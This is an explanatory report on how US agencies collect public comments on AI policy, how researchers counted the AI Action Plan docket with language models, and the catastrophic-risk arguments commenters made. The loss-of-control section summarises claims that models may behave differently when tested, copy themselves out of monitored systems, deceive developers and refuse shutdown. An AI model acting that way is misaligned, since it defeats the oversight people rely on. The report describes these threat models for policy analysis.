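# Public comments on AI policy and the safety arguments that reach government

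## How governments collect comments on AI policy

Before settling a policy on artificial intelligence, governments often publish a draft or a list of questions and invite anyone to respond in writing. These responses, called public comments, come from AI companies, trade associations, advocacy groups, academics and private individuals. In the United States, an agency keeps its notice, the comments and related papers in a public file called a docket, usually on Regulations.gov.

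Some commenters write about catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI contributes to mass death or to damage that society could not readily repair. US agencies mainly use two procedures to collect comments, and the procedure determines what officials must do with such an argument. In a request for information (RFI), which some agencies call a request for comment, the agency asks questions without attaching a draft rule and does not have to reply to comments. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency proposes a binding rule and must address significant objections before it issues the final version. Most of the well-known AI dockets are for RFIs.

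### Requests for information

An RFI starts with a notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. A typical one is *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the federal standards agency. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, asked how to secure AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own. It posed five groups of questions and marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time. Respondents had 60 days, from January 8 to March 9, 2026, to upload their answers, and NIST promised to post every relevant comment unedited.

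After that, the agency can largely decide how to use the comments. NIST promised to "consider all relevant comments" and said responses "may inform" its evaluations and technical guidelines, but it did not promise to answer any argument or to publish anything by a given date. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the President, was a little more definite in its 2024 docket on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It counted 332 written comments and said they would help inform a report to the President with its findings and recommendations (NTIA, 2024).

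The largest AI docket of this kind came in 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked which priority actions belonged in a national AI Action Plan. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and ran the docket with OSTP, posted 10,068 responses after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not address the question. The White House said the comment period lasted seven weeks, but the official dates, February 6 to March 15, are 37 days apart.

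Agencies also invite comments on drafts of voluntary guidance, as NIST did with AI 800-1, its advice to developers on managing the risk that people misuse their models. A draft gives commenters specific wording to respond to, but their legal position is about the same as with an RFI because the finished guidance is not binding.

### Notice-and-comment rulemaking

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies make binding rules. Bowers and Sheffner (2021), in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, set out the usual sequence:

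1. The agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the *Federal Register*.
2. Anyone may comment until the deadline.
3. The agency reviews the comments and decides whether to change the proposal.
4. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule, together with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose.

The Act sets no minimum length for the comment period. *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla 2011) reports 703 comment periods in notices and proposed rules from twelve days in 2010, with a median length of 32 days and a mean of about 39. Presidents Clinton and Obama had both called for 60 days.

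On a plain reading, the APA requires an agency only to consider comments. Courts added the duty to respond. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, traces it to decisions of the 1960s and 1970s, when judges treated silence on a serious objection as a sign that the agency had not reasoned properly. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described a response to "significant comments" as a procedural requirement of the Act itself.

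Courts commonly decide whether a comment is significant by asking whether it is relevant and whether the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted the point. An agency may disregard comments that are obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document. Volume counts for little, and the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, has concluded that nobody needs to read every copy of an identical comment. The standard is loose enough that courts have disagreed about the same letter. When a land conservancy warned the Treasury that a tax rule might discourage donations, one appeals court held that the Treasury's answer was too cursory, while another held that the letter was too general to need an answer.

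An agency can skip the advance comment period if it finds "good cause", such as when a delay would harm the public interest. The APA also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs from it. Agencies in a hurry often issue an interim final rule and typically take comments after it has taken effect. By then officials have committed to a text, and some courts have doubted that they will read the comments with an open mind. Levin thinks late comments still have some influence because agencies must respond to them.

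The Commerce Department used this route in November 2026 for a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text on November 15 and said it wanted to stop foreign customers from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect four days later. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, among other places. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from the APA's rulemaking and judicial-review provisions, so commenters lack the leverage they usually have over a binding rule.

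### Who can sue, and over what

That leverage comes mostly from the threat of a lawsuit. A person harmed by a final rule can ask a federal court to set it aside as "arbitrary and capricious", and an unanswered objection is good evidence for the claim. A single comment can help halt a rule, as in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), which Levin discusses. The Environmental Protection Agency had proposed an air-pollution plan for 23 states, and legal disputes then removed about half of them. Industry commenters had objected that the plan would not be cost-effective with fewer states. The Supreme Court halted the plan because the agency had offered no reasoned response. Justice Barrett, writing for four dissenters, found only one comment in the large file that raised the point, and she thought even that one was ambiguous.

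To sue over an agency's action, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that is traceable to the action and that a ruling would likely redress. Filing a comment does not create such an injury. The Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that even losing a legal right to comment does not give someone standing unless the loss affects some concrete interest. A company that never commented can still sue over a rule that harms it, and litigants can generally rely on objections that other people raised.

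These requirements probably favor AI developers over safety advocates. A developer that has to file reports under a new rule can point to the cost as its injury. Someone who thinks the rule is too weak to prevent a catastrophe has a harder time showing injury, since courts turn away plaintiffs whose injury is conjectural or shared by every other citizen. Safety comments may therefore do more to help an agency defend a strict rule, by putting reasons for it on the record, than to help anyone challenge a lax one.

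A strategy document is also harder to challenge in court because the APA allows review only of "final agency action". According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either determines rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The President is not an agency under the Act. Courts have declined to review both recommendations to the President and a strategy in an agency's budget request. Non-binding guidance is often unreviewable too, although courts disagree about which guidance they can review.

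The AI Action Plan would very likely fail the test, because it only recommends policies and imposes no duties on anyone outside government. A commenter whose argument the White House ignored can complain to Congress or the press, but has no grounds to sue. If an agency later writes a binding rule to carry out part of the plan, the agency normally has to take comments on it, and the duty to respond applies then.

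### The main AI dockets

The newest dockets use different terms. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies applied the change unevenly. CAISI now appears as "CAISSI" in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announces a draft on evaluations. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

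| Opened | Agency | Question or proposal | Comments, or closing date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | NTIA | Which policies, such as audits and assessments, would make AI developers accountable? | More than 1,400 | *AI Accountability Policy Report*, March 2024 |
| February 2024 | NTIA | What are the risks and benefits of open-weight models? | 332 | Report on models with widely available weights, July 2024 |
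| July 2024 | NIST | Draft guidance on misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Second round closed March 2025 | Second draft, January 2025; NIST still cited that draft a year later |
| September 2024 | Commerce Department (BIS) | Proposed rule: regular reports to government from developers of frontier models and owners of large computing clusters | Closed October 2024 | No final rule before President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025 |
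| February 2025 | OSTP, with NITRD | Which priority actions belong in the AI Action Plan? | 10,068 posted | *America's AI Action Plan*, July 2025 |
| January 2026 | NIST (CAISI) | How can developers and users secure AI agents? | Closed March 9, 2026 | NIST promised no specific document |
| November 2026 | Commerce Department (BIS) | Interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips | No comment period before it took effect | In force since November 19, 2026 |
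| November 2026 | NIST (CAISSI) | Draft guidance on evaluating uplift (SP 2400-801) | Open until February 22, 2027 | Comment period still open |

Only the 2024 reporting proposal gave the public a draft of a binding rule to comment on. It concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In one of the smaller dockets, NIST asked the public in August 2026 how to adapt its public database of software flaws to AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

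Some important policies never appear on a docket in a form the public can read. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not released the text as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Uptake and influence

An argument can appear in a policy without having changed it. This report therefore uses "uptake" when an argument or proposal that commenters made appears in a government document, and "influence" only when the policy would have been different without the comment.

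In its January notice for the 2026 agents docket, before anyone had commented, NIST had already listed models that "pursue misaligned objectives", meaning goals their developers did not intend, among the risks. If many respondents urge CAISI to treat such objectives as a security risk, and its eventual guidelines do so, that would be uptake, but the guidelines might have been the same without any comments.

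Usually the alternative explanation is harder to see. Officials may have picked up the idea in a meeting, or from the same research that the commenter had read. If fifty organizations make the same request, any one letter may have made no difference. A comment can also influence a policy without adding anything to it, for example by persuading an agency to delete a clause. Agencies sometimes draft a policy to avoid an objection before anyone files it. In a letter to Congress that Levin quotes, the American Bar Association's administrative law section said that agencies know which issues commenters will raise and anticipate them.

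Better evidence of influence would be a draft from before the comment period that can be compared with the final text, or an official explanation of why the text changed. Rulemaking normally produces both, though Levin observes that agencies often do not identify who raised an issue. With an RFI, there is no earlier draft, and the agency has no duty to explain its decisions.

### Framings

Commenters who want the same policy often describe the problem in different ways, and each such description is a framing. A proposal that developers test frontier models before release could rest on any of these:

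- Loss of control: AI systems act against human intentions, and people cannot reliably stop or correct them.
- Misuse: people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development.
- National security: a rival state steals, sabotages or overtakes American AI.
- Civil rights: AI systems discriminate, or help others to watch and control people.

Commenters can support other requests with equally varied arguments. They can argue for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject, by citing competition with China or the cost of complying with many different state laws.

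Agencies also frame the questions they ask, and respondents have reason to follow that framing. OSTP asked for actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements, in the wording that NITRD published. CAISI asked about security. NIST's notice mentioned catastrophic harm to public safety, for instance through chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but it also raised the concern that security problems would slow the adoption of AI. NIST said it was not seeking feedback on people who misuse agents to carry out cyberattacks. Someone concerned about loss of control could still answer on topic by writing about agents with misaligned objectives as a threat to computer systems, but a search of the docket for "loss of control" could easily miss that comment.

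## Counts of the 10,068 comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan docket contains about 4.5 million words, which *Listening at Scale* (Meyers, 2025) equates to nine or ten weeks of full-time reading. Most researchers who wanted to count its contents have therefore used language models to sort the submissions.

Two of these counts cover the whole docket and include a category close to catastrophic risk. A think tank sorted policy recommendations by topic, and researchers at Harvard Kennedy School labeled each commenter's general outlook on AI. Both counts are useful for seeing who wrote and what the biggest themes were, but they don't reliably measure how many commenters worried about catastrophe, mainly because such comments are probably rare and the categories are loosely defined.

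### Recommendations sorted by topic

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank, published *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) five days after the White House released the comments. IFP used AI to extract recommendations from the submissions and put them in a searchable database.

Individuals sent 9,313 of the submissions, or around 93%. About 95% of those concerned AI and copyright, and many dealt with the effects on artists. That leaves about 470 on other subjects, although a submission about copyright can also mention other dangers. IFP describes over 90% of the individual submissions as extremely short, non-substantive and negative in tone. Around 40% were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym.

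IFP extracted 4,784 policy recommendations from the 721 submissions by organizations, an average of between six and seven each. It then grouped the recommendations into 20 topics and tagged each recommendation with at least one. The table shows the eight topics that IFP discusses in detail, with counts converted to shares.

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 | Typical requests |
|---|---|---|---|
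| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 23.6% | Faster permits, more electricity, domestic chip production |
| Security | 721 | 15.1% | Protecting trained models from theft, using AI to find software flaws |
| Talent and education | 662 | 13.8% | Immigration reform, retraining, AI lessons in schools |
| Evidence of risks | 605 | 12.6% | Model testing, incident reporting, research on how models work internally |
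| Government procurement | 476 | 9.9% | Quicker approval of AI products for federal use |
| Basic science | 462 | 9.7% | Research grants, access to computing power |
| Export controls | 194 | 4.1% | More staff and better enforcement tools for BIS |
| Open source | 156 | 3.3% | Funding for open models, assessment of their risks |

These shares can add up to more than 100% because one recommendation can have several tags. A proposal that NIST test frontier models for hacking ability might count under security, evidence of risks and "standards & regulation", but it would add only one to the total of 4,784 recommendations. The eight rows add up to 92% without "standards & regulation" and "data & IP", two of the three most popular topics. Each of those must have at least as many recommendations as security, so including them would bring the sum above 120%, before counting the other ten topics.

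For the same reason, adding the security and evidence-of-risks rows doesn't give a share for "safety". The share of recommendations with at least one of the two tags is between 15% (if every recommendation about evidence of risks also had the security tag) and 28% (if none did).

Even that range would not measure concern about catastrophe, because comments from a hospital that wants diagnostic software tested and a group that fears loss of control could both be tagged as evidence of risks. The tags also don't show the direction of a recommendation. Most of the 194 recommendations on export controls were about making the controls stronger or more effective, but many others were about streamlining them and reducing their cost to American companies.

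Counting recommendations also gives more weight to submissions that make many requests. For example, the database lists a joint letter from the Open Source Initiative and the Apereo Foundation as three recommendations. A trade association with fifteen requests would have five times that letter's weight in the table.

IFP then compared the topics across ten types of organization. Think tanks focused more on security and export controls, while advocacy organizations focused more on ethics, civil rights, data and intellectual property. Frontier AI developers wrote relatively often about infrastructure, deregulation and engagement abroad, and IFP describes them as "avoiding" ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

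This result is striking because these developers know the most about what their models can do. But IFP was comparing them with other organizations, and it gave no figure. Very few companies build frontier models, so a single unusual submission could change the pattern. A company could also rank low on evidence of risks because it made far more requests about other subjects, such as power plants, than about testing.

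IFP also recorded which part of government each recommendation was meant for. Of the recommendations that named an office, about 8% named NIST or the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), including roughly 2% that named the institute itself.

### Worldviews sorted by type of commenter

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to identify the outlook on AI behind each submission. The instructions to the model described six "worldviews" from an earlier Harvard paper and listed phrases typical of each.

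| Worldview | Main concern | Some of the listed phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Speed, innovation and deregulation | "cut red tape", "compete with China" |
| Responsible AI Advocate | Fair, accountable and transparent development | "bias mitigation", "human oversight" |
| Open AI Innovator | Open-source models and shared data | "open weights", "democratize" |
| Safety Advocate | Long-term and catastrophic risks from advanced AI | "existential harm", "AI alignment", "containment" |
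| Public Interest AI | Public welfare, inclusion and civil liberties | "consent", "opt-out", "creators" |
| National Security Hawk | AI as an asset in defense and global competition | "export controls", "adversary", "containment" |

The pipeline had four main steps:

1. The researchers had two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, classify comments, and compared the results. The models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution and about 85% of the time on worldview.
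2. They chose Gemini for the full docket because it cost much less, and added counterexamples and rules for ambiguous cases to the prompt.
3. Gemini assigned each submission to Big Tech, Small Tech or Civil Society, gave it a primary and a secondary worldview with a one-sentence justification, and marked it "keep" or "discard".
4. The researchers corrected a few mistakes by hand. Gemini had counted one Microsoft engineer's personal comment as Big Tech, for example, and they moved it to Civil Society.

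Gemini discarded 485 of the 10,068 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that dismissed AI as a scam. The remaining 9,583 were 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech and 9,318 from Civil Society. These had 18,703 labels in total, two per comment except for 463 Civil Society comments that had no valid second label.

Carvão and colleagues' filter kept about 95% of the docket, whereas IFP took its policy recommendations from about 7% of it. The 463 comments with a single label illustrate the difference, since Carvão and colleagues describe them as deeply skeptical of AI and without detailed policy recommendations. Most condemned the use of copyrighted work as theft, and some called for a halt to further AI development.

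The researchers also read 45 submissions closely, including all 16 from Big Tech. The companies agreed on American leadership and mostly opposed heavy regulation. But the researchers found OpenAI, Meta and Amazon to be accelerationist, while IBM, Microsoft and Intel were closer to the Responsible AI group, as were the smaller firms Workday and ServiceNow. Venture capital firms were the most hostile to regulation. Advocacy groups in the sample wrote mainly about rights, discrimination and accountability, which few companies focused on.

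Carvão and colleagues describe safety advocacy as "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic as the notable exception. They also list Intel as a safety advocate, but on weaker grounds. Intel recommended secure computing hardware and tools for tracing where data comes from, which have little to do with the long-term and catastrophic risks in the prompt's definition of safety advocacy.

Anthropic is also an exception to IFP's finding that frontier developers were "avoiding" the evidence-of-risks topic. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to require tests for national-security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. Both requests fit IFP's description of the topic, so the finding must describe a tendency among frontier developers rather than all of them.

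The close reading covers safety advocates outside industry much less well. The sample included the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied on catastrophic risk, but the paper discusses only Anthropic and Intel in relation to the safety worldview.

### The coding rules

Some of the prompt's rules make it hard to separate safety from other concerns. For example, "containment" was a cue for both the Safety Advocate and the National Security Hawk labels. In AI safety it means keeping a system within limits set by people, and in foreign policy it means limiting the power of a rival state. Since every comment could have two labels, Gemini could assign both without distinguishing which sense the writer meant.

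The prompt required Gemini to infer the writer's underlying priorities rather than rely solely on key phrases, which probably made the overlap less harmful than it would be in a simple word search. But other rules could also put safety concerns in other categories. Under one, a comment counted as National Security Hawk if it emphasized American AI leadership in international competition. Given how OSTP had worded its request, a commenter who wanted tests for dangerous capabilities had good reason to present them as a way to stay ahead of China. "Human oversight" was a cue for Responsible AI, although a person worried about loss of control might well use the phrase.

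Another problem is that Gemini had to give every writer two worldviews, even a writer with only one concern. The percentages are therefore shares of labels, not shares of writers. If every company in a group had safety as one of its two worldviews, safety would still make up only half of the group's labels.

The rule for Civil Society has the largest effect on the comparison between groups. The category included individuals, nonprofits, universities, governments and media outlets, along with all trade associations and large companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. If IFP's count of 9,313 individuals is right, individuals make up about 95% of the category even if all 485 discarded comments came from them.

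A chart that sets "Civil Society" against "Big Tech" mostly compares thousands of people writing about copyright with 16 corporate policy departments. It shows little about how nonprofits or universities differ from companies. The researchers also prompted for finer tags, such as "Nonprofit" and "Academia", and posted their data online, so someone could redo the comparison without the individuals.

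### Errors on a rare category

The 85% agreement between models does not show that the safety labels were correct. Two models can make the same mistake, and Carvão and colleagues do not report how often the models' labels matched labels assigned by people. The 85% also covers all six worldviews together. If only 1% of comments were about safety, the two models could disagree on every one of them and still agree on 85% of all comments.

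As a hypothetical example, suppose that 96 of the 9,583 comments, about 1%, are truly safety-first, and that the model finds all of them but also wrongly gives the safety label to 2% of the other 9,487, or about 190. It would label 286 comments as safety comments, about two thirds of them wrongly, and the safety share of the docket would appear to be 3% instead of 1%.

The result depends heavily on the error rate:

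| Share of other comments wrongly labeled as safety | Wrong labels | All safety labels | Share of safety labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 105 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 47 | 143 | 33% |
| 2% | 190 | 286 | 66% |
| 5% | 474 | 570 | 83% |

The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. The model with the 2% error rate would label 98% of all comments correctly. A model that never used the safety label would be correct on 99% of them, but it would miss every safety comment.

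The best available test suggests that a 2% error rate is plausible. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, classify 1,260 comments on a Department of Agriculture rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-assistance benefits. The models distinguished support from opposition with 91% to 96% accuracy on 150 comments that the researchers had labeled themselves.

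Classifying comments by theme was much harder. Given 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up, the models chose the right one between 41% and 70% of the time. If the best model's errors had been spread evenly over the 16 wrong categories, each category would have received just under 2% of the comments that belonged elsewhere. But errors probably go more often to categories that resemble the right one, which for safety comments in the Action Plan docket would be national security and Responsible AI.

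All four models agreed on 30% of the comments when they were given the experts' categories, but on only 1.4% when they could invent their own. Najera and colleagues argue that many comments support more than one reasonable reading, so a disagreement is not always a mistake. Their test covered one food policy docket and is not directly comparable with the Harvard check, which used two models and six labels. Their results still cast some doubt on IFP's 20 topics, because another model might have divided the same recommendations quite differently.

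Missed cases are a better explanation than false safety labels for why the label was rare among companies, especially if the rule on American leadership put company submissions about dangerous models in the national-security group. False labels would make the label look more common. At a 2% error rate, the 265 submissions from Big Tech and Small Tech would produce about five of them. Missed cases are less of a concern for Big Tech, because the researchers read all 16 of its submissions themselves. The finding for Small Tech's 249 submissions depends more on Gemini.

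In the example, a person could improve the count by reading all 286 flagged comments in a few days and removing those flagged by mistake. Finding missed comments takes more work. If the model had missed 19 of the 96, they would be scattered among some 9,300 others, and a random sample of 500 would contain about one.

Small errors matter less for the largest figures. Copyright was a concern in about 95% of individual submissions, and it would still be a majority concern if that figure were off by a few percentage points. The counts can also show roughly who took part and which requests many organizations shared, but they do not measure how good an argument was or whether any official read it.

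The counts also don't measure public opinion, because nobody sampled the public. People decided for themselves whether to write, and artists evidently had a strong reason to. Carvão and colleagues nonetheless call the docket a "representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI". The total that NITRD posted excludes duplicates, so it doesn't show how many people sent the same letter.

### Newer and smaller counts

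IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, has since analyzed the same docket. Its *AI in every home* puts the number of comments from organizations at about 755, compared with IFP's 721. The difference is probably one of definition, because subtracting IFP's 9,313 individuals from the total of 10,068 gives exactly 755. IFP therefore seems to have left 34 submissions out of both groups, and the two counts may share a source.

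IAPP read the organizational comments for common priorities but did not publish a table of topics. It found organizations split between those that wanted to drive innovation and those that wanted more federal guardrails, though many in the first group also saw some need for guardrails. A company that Gemini marked as accelerationist in the Harvard labels may therefore still have asked for some regulation.

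The newest count of the docket is *Whose Voice Counts?* (May 2026), in which Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues used topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found that individuals had strong concerns about AI's impact on life, while other groups were more concerned with its development. They also compared these topics with the final plan, which they thought mainly reflected private-sector concerns. Topic modeling avoids the problem of overlapping cues because it does not start from a fixed list of labels. However, the researcher still has to decide what each group of words means, and a concern as rare as loss of control may not form a group.

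Meyers, a Microsoft employee, ran the docket through OpenAI models in July 2025 to demonstrate the company's cloud services. The models rated 86% of the comments as negative, and these averaged 227 words. If the total of 4.5 million words is right, the other 14% averaged about 1,800 words each and contained more than half of the text, so weighting comments by length would make the docket look much less negative. Meyers did not report checking the ratings against human judgments, so the 86% is a rough estimate.

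Researchers who combine several dockets have to decide which comments to keep, and their choices can exclude most of the public. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal AI dockets and kept 2,664, or about 19%. A rule excluding submissions shorter than two pages removed 10,452 comments, 8,327 of them from individuals. The researchers also dropped copies of campaign letters.

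The filter suits their purpose of studying the evidence that commenters cite, but it would be a poor way to measure public worry. The Harvard count would probably include a parent who sent three sentences about human extinction, but this count and IFP's list of recommendations would not.

NITRD posted only 333 responses to a later request for comments on rewriting the government's strategic plan for AI research and development. It said officials would also consider the comments already submitted for the Action Plan, so some of those 10,068 may count toward both policies.

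In 2025 Canada held a consultation of similar size to prepare a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants, 83% of them individuals, gave over 64,600 answers to the government's questions. In February 2026 the government published a summary written with the help of AI, but did not state how many people had raised each theme. The department responsible said that its system sorted at least 90% of responses correctly, without explaining how it had measured this. Like the 85% in the Harvard study, this overall figure is little guide to accuracy on rare themes.

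The technology news site BetaKit tried to supply the missing numbers with a keyword search in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. The search is easy to repeat, but it treated words such as "ethical" and "privacy" as possible signs of concern, and a company can use both to praise its own product. The search covered economic growth, productivity, ethical harms and environmental harms, but had no separate theme for catastrophic risk.

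## What submissions say about catastrophic risk

Commenters have argued about AI catastrophe most directly in NTIA's 2024 docket on open-weight models and OSTP's 2025 docket on the AI Action Plan. NTIA asked which risks were most severe and which were most likely, so its respondents took positions on the same questions. OSTP asked for actions that would strengthen American AI, and its respondents could leave catastrophe out or present it as a different kind of issue.

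Commenters who worry about catastrophic risk mostly cite loss of control, misuse and rival states. Opponents reply that such fears are speculative, while civil rights groups point to harm that AI already causes.

### Loss of control

The fullest case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of AI more capable than people. In its reply to NTIA, MIRI (2024) argued roughly as follows:

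1. AI systems will become much more capable, and developers cannot reliably predict what a system will be able to do before they train it.
2. Testing afterwards does not settle the matter, because people keep finding prompts and add-on software that draw new abilities out of an existing model.
3. A model may also notice that someone is testing it and behave differently. MIRI pointed to an early sign of this in Claude 3 Opus, then a new Anthropic model.
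4. A sufficiently capable system could copy itself to a computer where nobody can monitor it, which MIRI called "self-exfiltration". It might need to be good at hacking or at manipulating people.
5. People might then be unable to stop it, and the outcome could be as bad as human extinction.

MIRI's submission did not explain why a system would act against its developers' wishes, and instead linked to researchers and companies who share the concern. It also conceded that the AI of early 2024 probably posed no such risk, so its evidence was mostly expert opinion and extrapolation. MIRI has since gone much further than asking for care over open models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

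The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, described a different route to disaster in its Action Plan filing, *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025). It said AI is likely to direct most American weapons, the energy grid and communications, so even a moderate failure could cut people off from critical infrastructure, and a "total loss of control" could kill millions. On this account, disaster could happen because institutions depend on AI before it is reliable, even if the AI never escapes from anywhere. As evidence, the Center said that advanced models already "deceive their creators, and refuse human orders to shut down".

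Zack Davis, a computer programmer, sent OSTP a one-page comment as "a mere concerned citizen". He thought many fears about the misuse of existing systems were "overblown", but he saw "a serious risk of humans losing control of our own creations" once machines can do everything people can do and more. His main evidence was a 2023 statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Hundreds of experts had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

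Davis acknowledged that his argument about arbitrarily powerful AI did little to explain how the world would get there. He found it hard to judge when the danger would arrive or which policy would help, but he still thought the progress of the previous twelve years showed that it was "not too early to act in some way".

The best reply in the NTIA docket concerns research rather than the danger itself. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI, published a letter from 21 researchers and advocates who argued that open models "might allow us to mitigate the very same risks that their skeptics decry". Scientists outside the big companies need the weights to study how models work and to test their safeguards. MIRI accepted this as a reason to keep the models of the time fairly open, but wanted researchers to have controlled access to stronger ones.

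### Biological and cyber misuse

MIRI disagreed with Davis about misuse, which it considered the main catastrophic danger from the models of 2024. A chatbot can reduce the effort an attack takes by combining information and adapting it to a particular person in ways that a search engine cannot, and by doing parts of a cyberattack that would otherwise need human labor.

The evidence on biological weapons changed between the two dockets. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported that its study of GPT-4 as an aid to creating biological threats found "no significant marginal risk". A year later, Anthropic (2025) told OSTP that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". Anthropic found this in its own tests and said that voluntary exercises with the US and UK AI safety institutes had validated it. The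 two companies tested different models, so the results don't establish a trend, but Anthropic's finding makes it harder to dismiss the misuse argument as conjecture.

Anthropic also tested R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons even when the user was plainly malicious. This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds, because a model can answer without giving useful information, and Anthropic acknowledged that R1 itself did not have capabilities that threatened national security. The finding matters mostly if developers later release stronger models that refuse as rarely.

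OpenAI gave the most concrete example of hacking. It had worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI did not say how much the models had helped them, but it stressed that it could stop them only because they were using models on its own servers. If it had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines.

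### Marginal risk in the open-weights docket

NTIA's respondents disagreed about how much that kind of control is worth. The positions of three of them show the range:

| Question | MIRI | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the gravest risk? | Weapons and cyberattacks soon, loss of control later | Catastrophe from future models, with unknown likelihood | American limits on open models while other countries carry on |
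| Can a developer limit harm after publishing the weights? | Probably not | Often not, so society should prepare its defenses | It cannot patch the model, but outsiders help find flaws |
| When is publication acceptable? | When one can be confident it will not cause significant harm | For the costliest models, after testing and reducing any high risk | Case by case, after weighing risks and business needs |

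Many defenders of open models argued in terms of marginal risk, which means the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and existing tools. The researchers behind the Stanford HAI letter proposed five steps for assessing it. Applied to phishing, in which criminals use deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software, the steps would look like this:

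1. Describe the threat: a criminal uses an open model to write convincing emails in bulk.
2. Establish the background: phishing is much older than language models, and companies have defenses such as multifactor authentication.
3. Find evidence of how much the open model adds.
4. Consider how well defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI to detect the emails.
5. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

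Meta (2024) also used phishing as its example, and concluded that language models "do not necessarily increase this cybersecurity risk" because the harm comes only when somebody acts on the email. That conclusion is hasty, because if a model writes more persuasive emails, more people will act on them. The third step is supposed to measure how many.

The researchers reviewed studies of seven dangers: targeted phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse images. They found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk in the studies of the first six, which left out steps such as a comparison with existing technology. For child sexual abuse images, a 2023 study had done the full analysis and shown that open models increased the risk. In their own preliminary assessments, the researchers judged the marginal risk considerable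 for non-consensual sexual images and low for tools that find software flaws automatically.

The researchers claimed only that the evidence was too limited for a decisive recommendation. An incomplete study of biological weapons does not show that open models add no biological risk. All seven dangers in the review are things that people do with AI. They do not include loss of control, so the review did not address MIRI's main worry about future systems.

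The idea of marginal risk appealed to groups with different interests. Meta, which wanted to keep publishing its Llama models, used this test, and so did two public interest groups, in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) and *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024). The data company Databricks thought the benefits so far outweighed the marginal risks that developers should be free to publish weights even for frontier models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. That page summarizes 31 filings, nearly all of them favorable to openness, and omits those of MIRI and OpenAI. NTIA adopted a similar definition of marginal risk in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*.

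How risky an open model looks depends a lot on what it is compared with. Suppose that each of five successive open models makes some attack 2% more likely than the model before it. Each release looks nearly harmless next to its predecessor, but together they make the attack about 10% more likely. Comparing an open model with an equally capable closed one can also mislead, because the closed model's developer can still cut off an attacker's access.

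### Irreversible release

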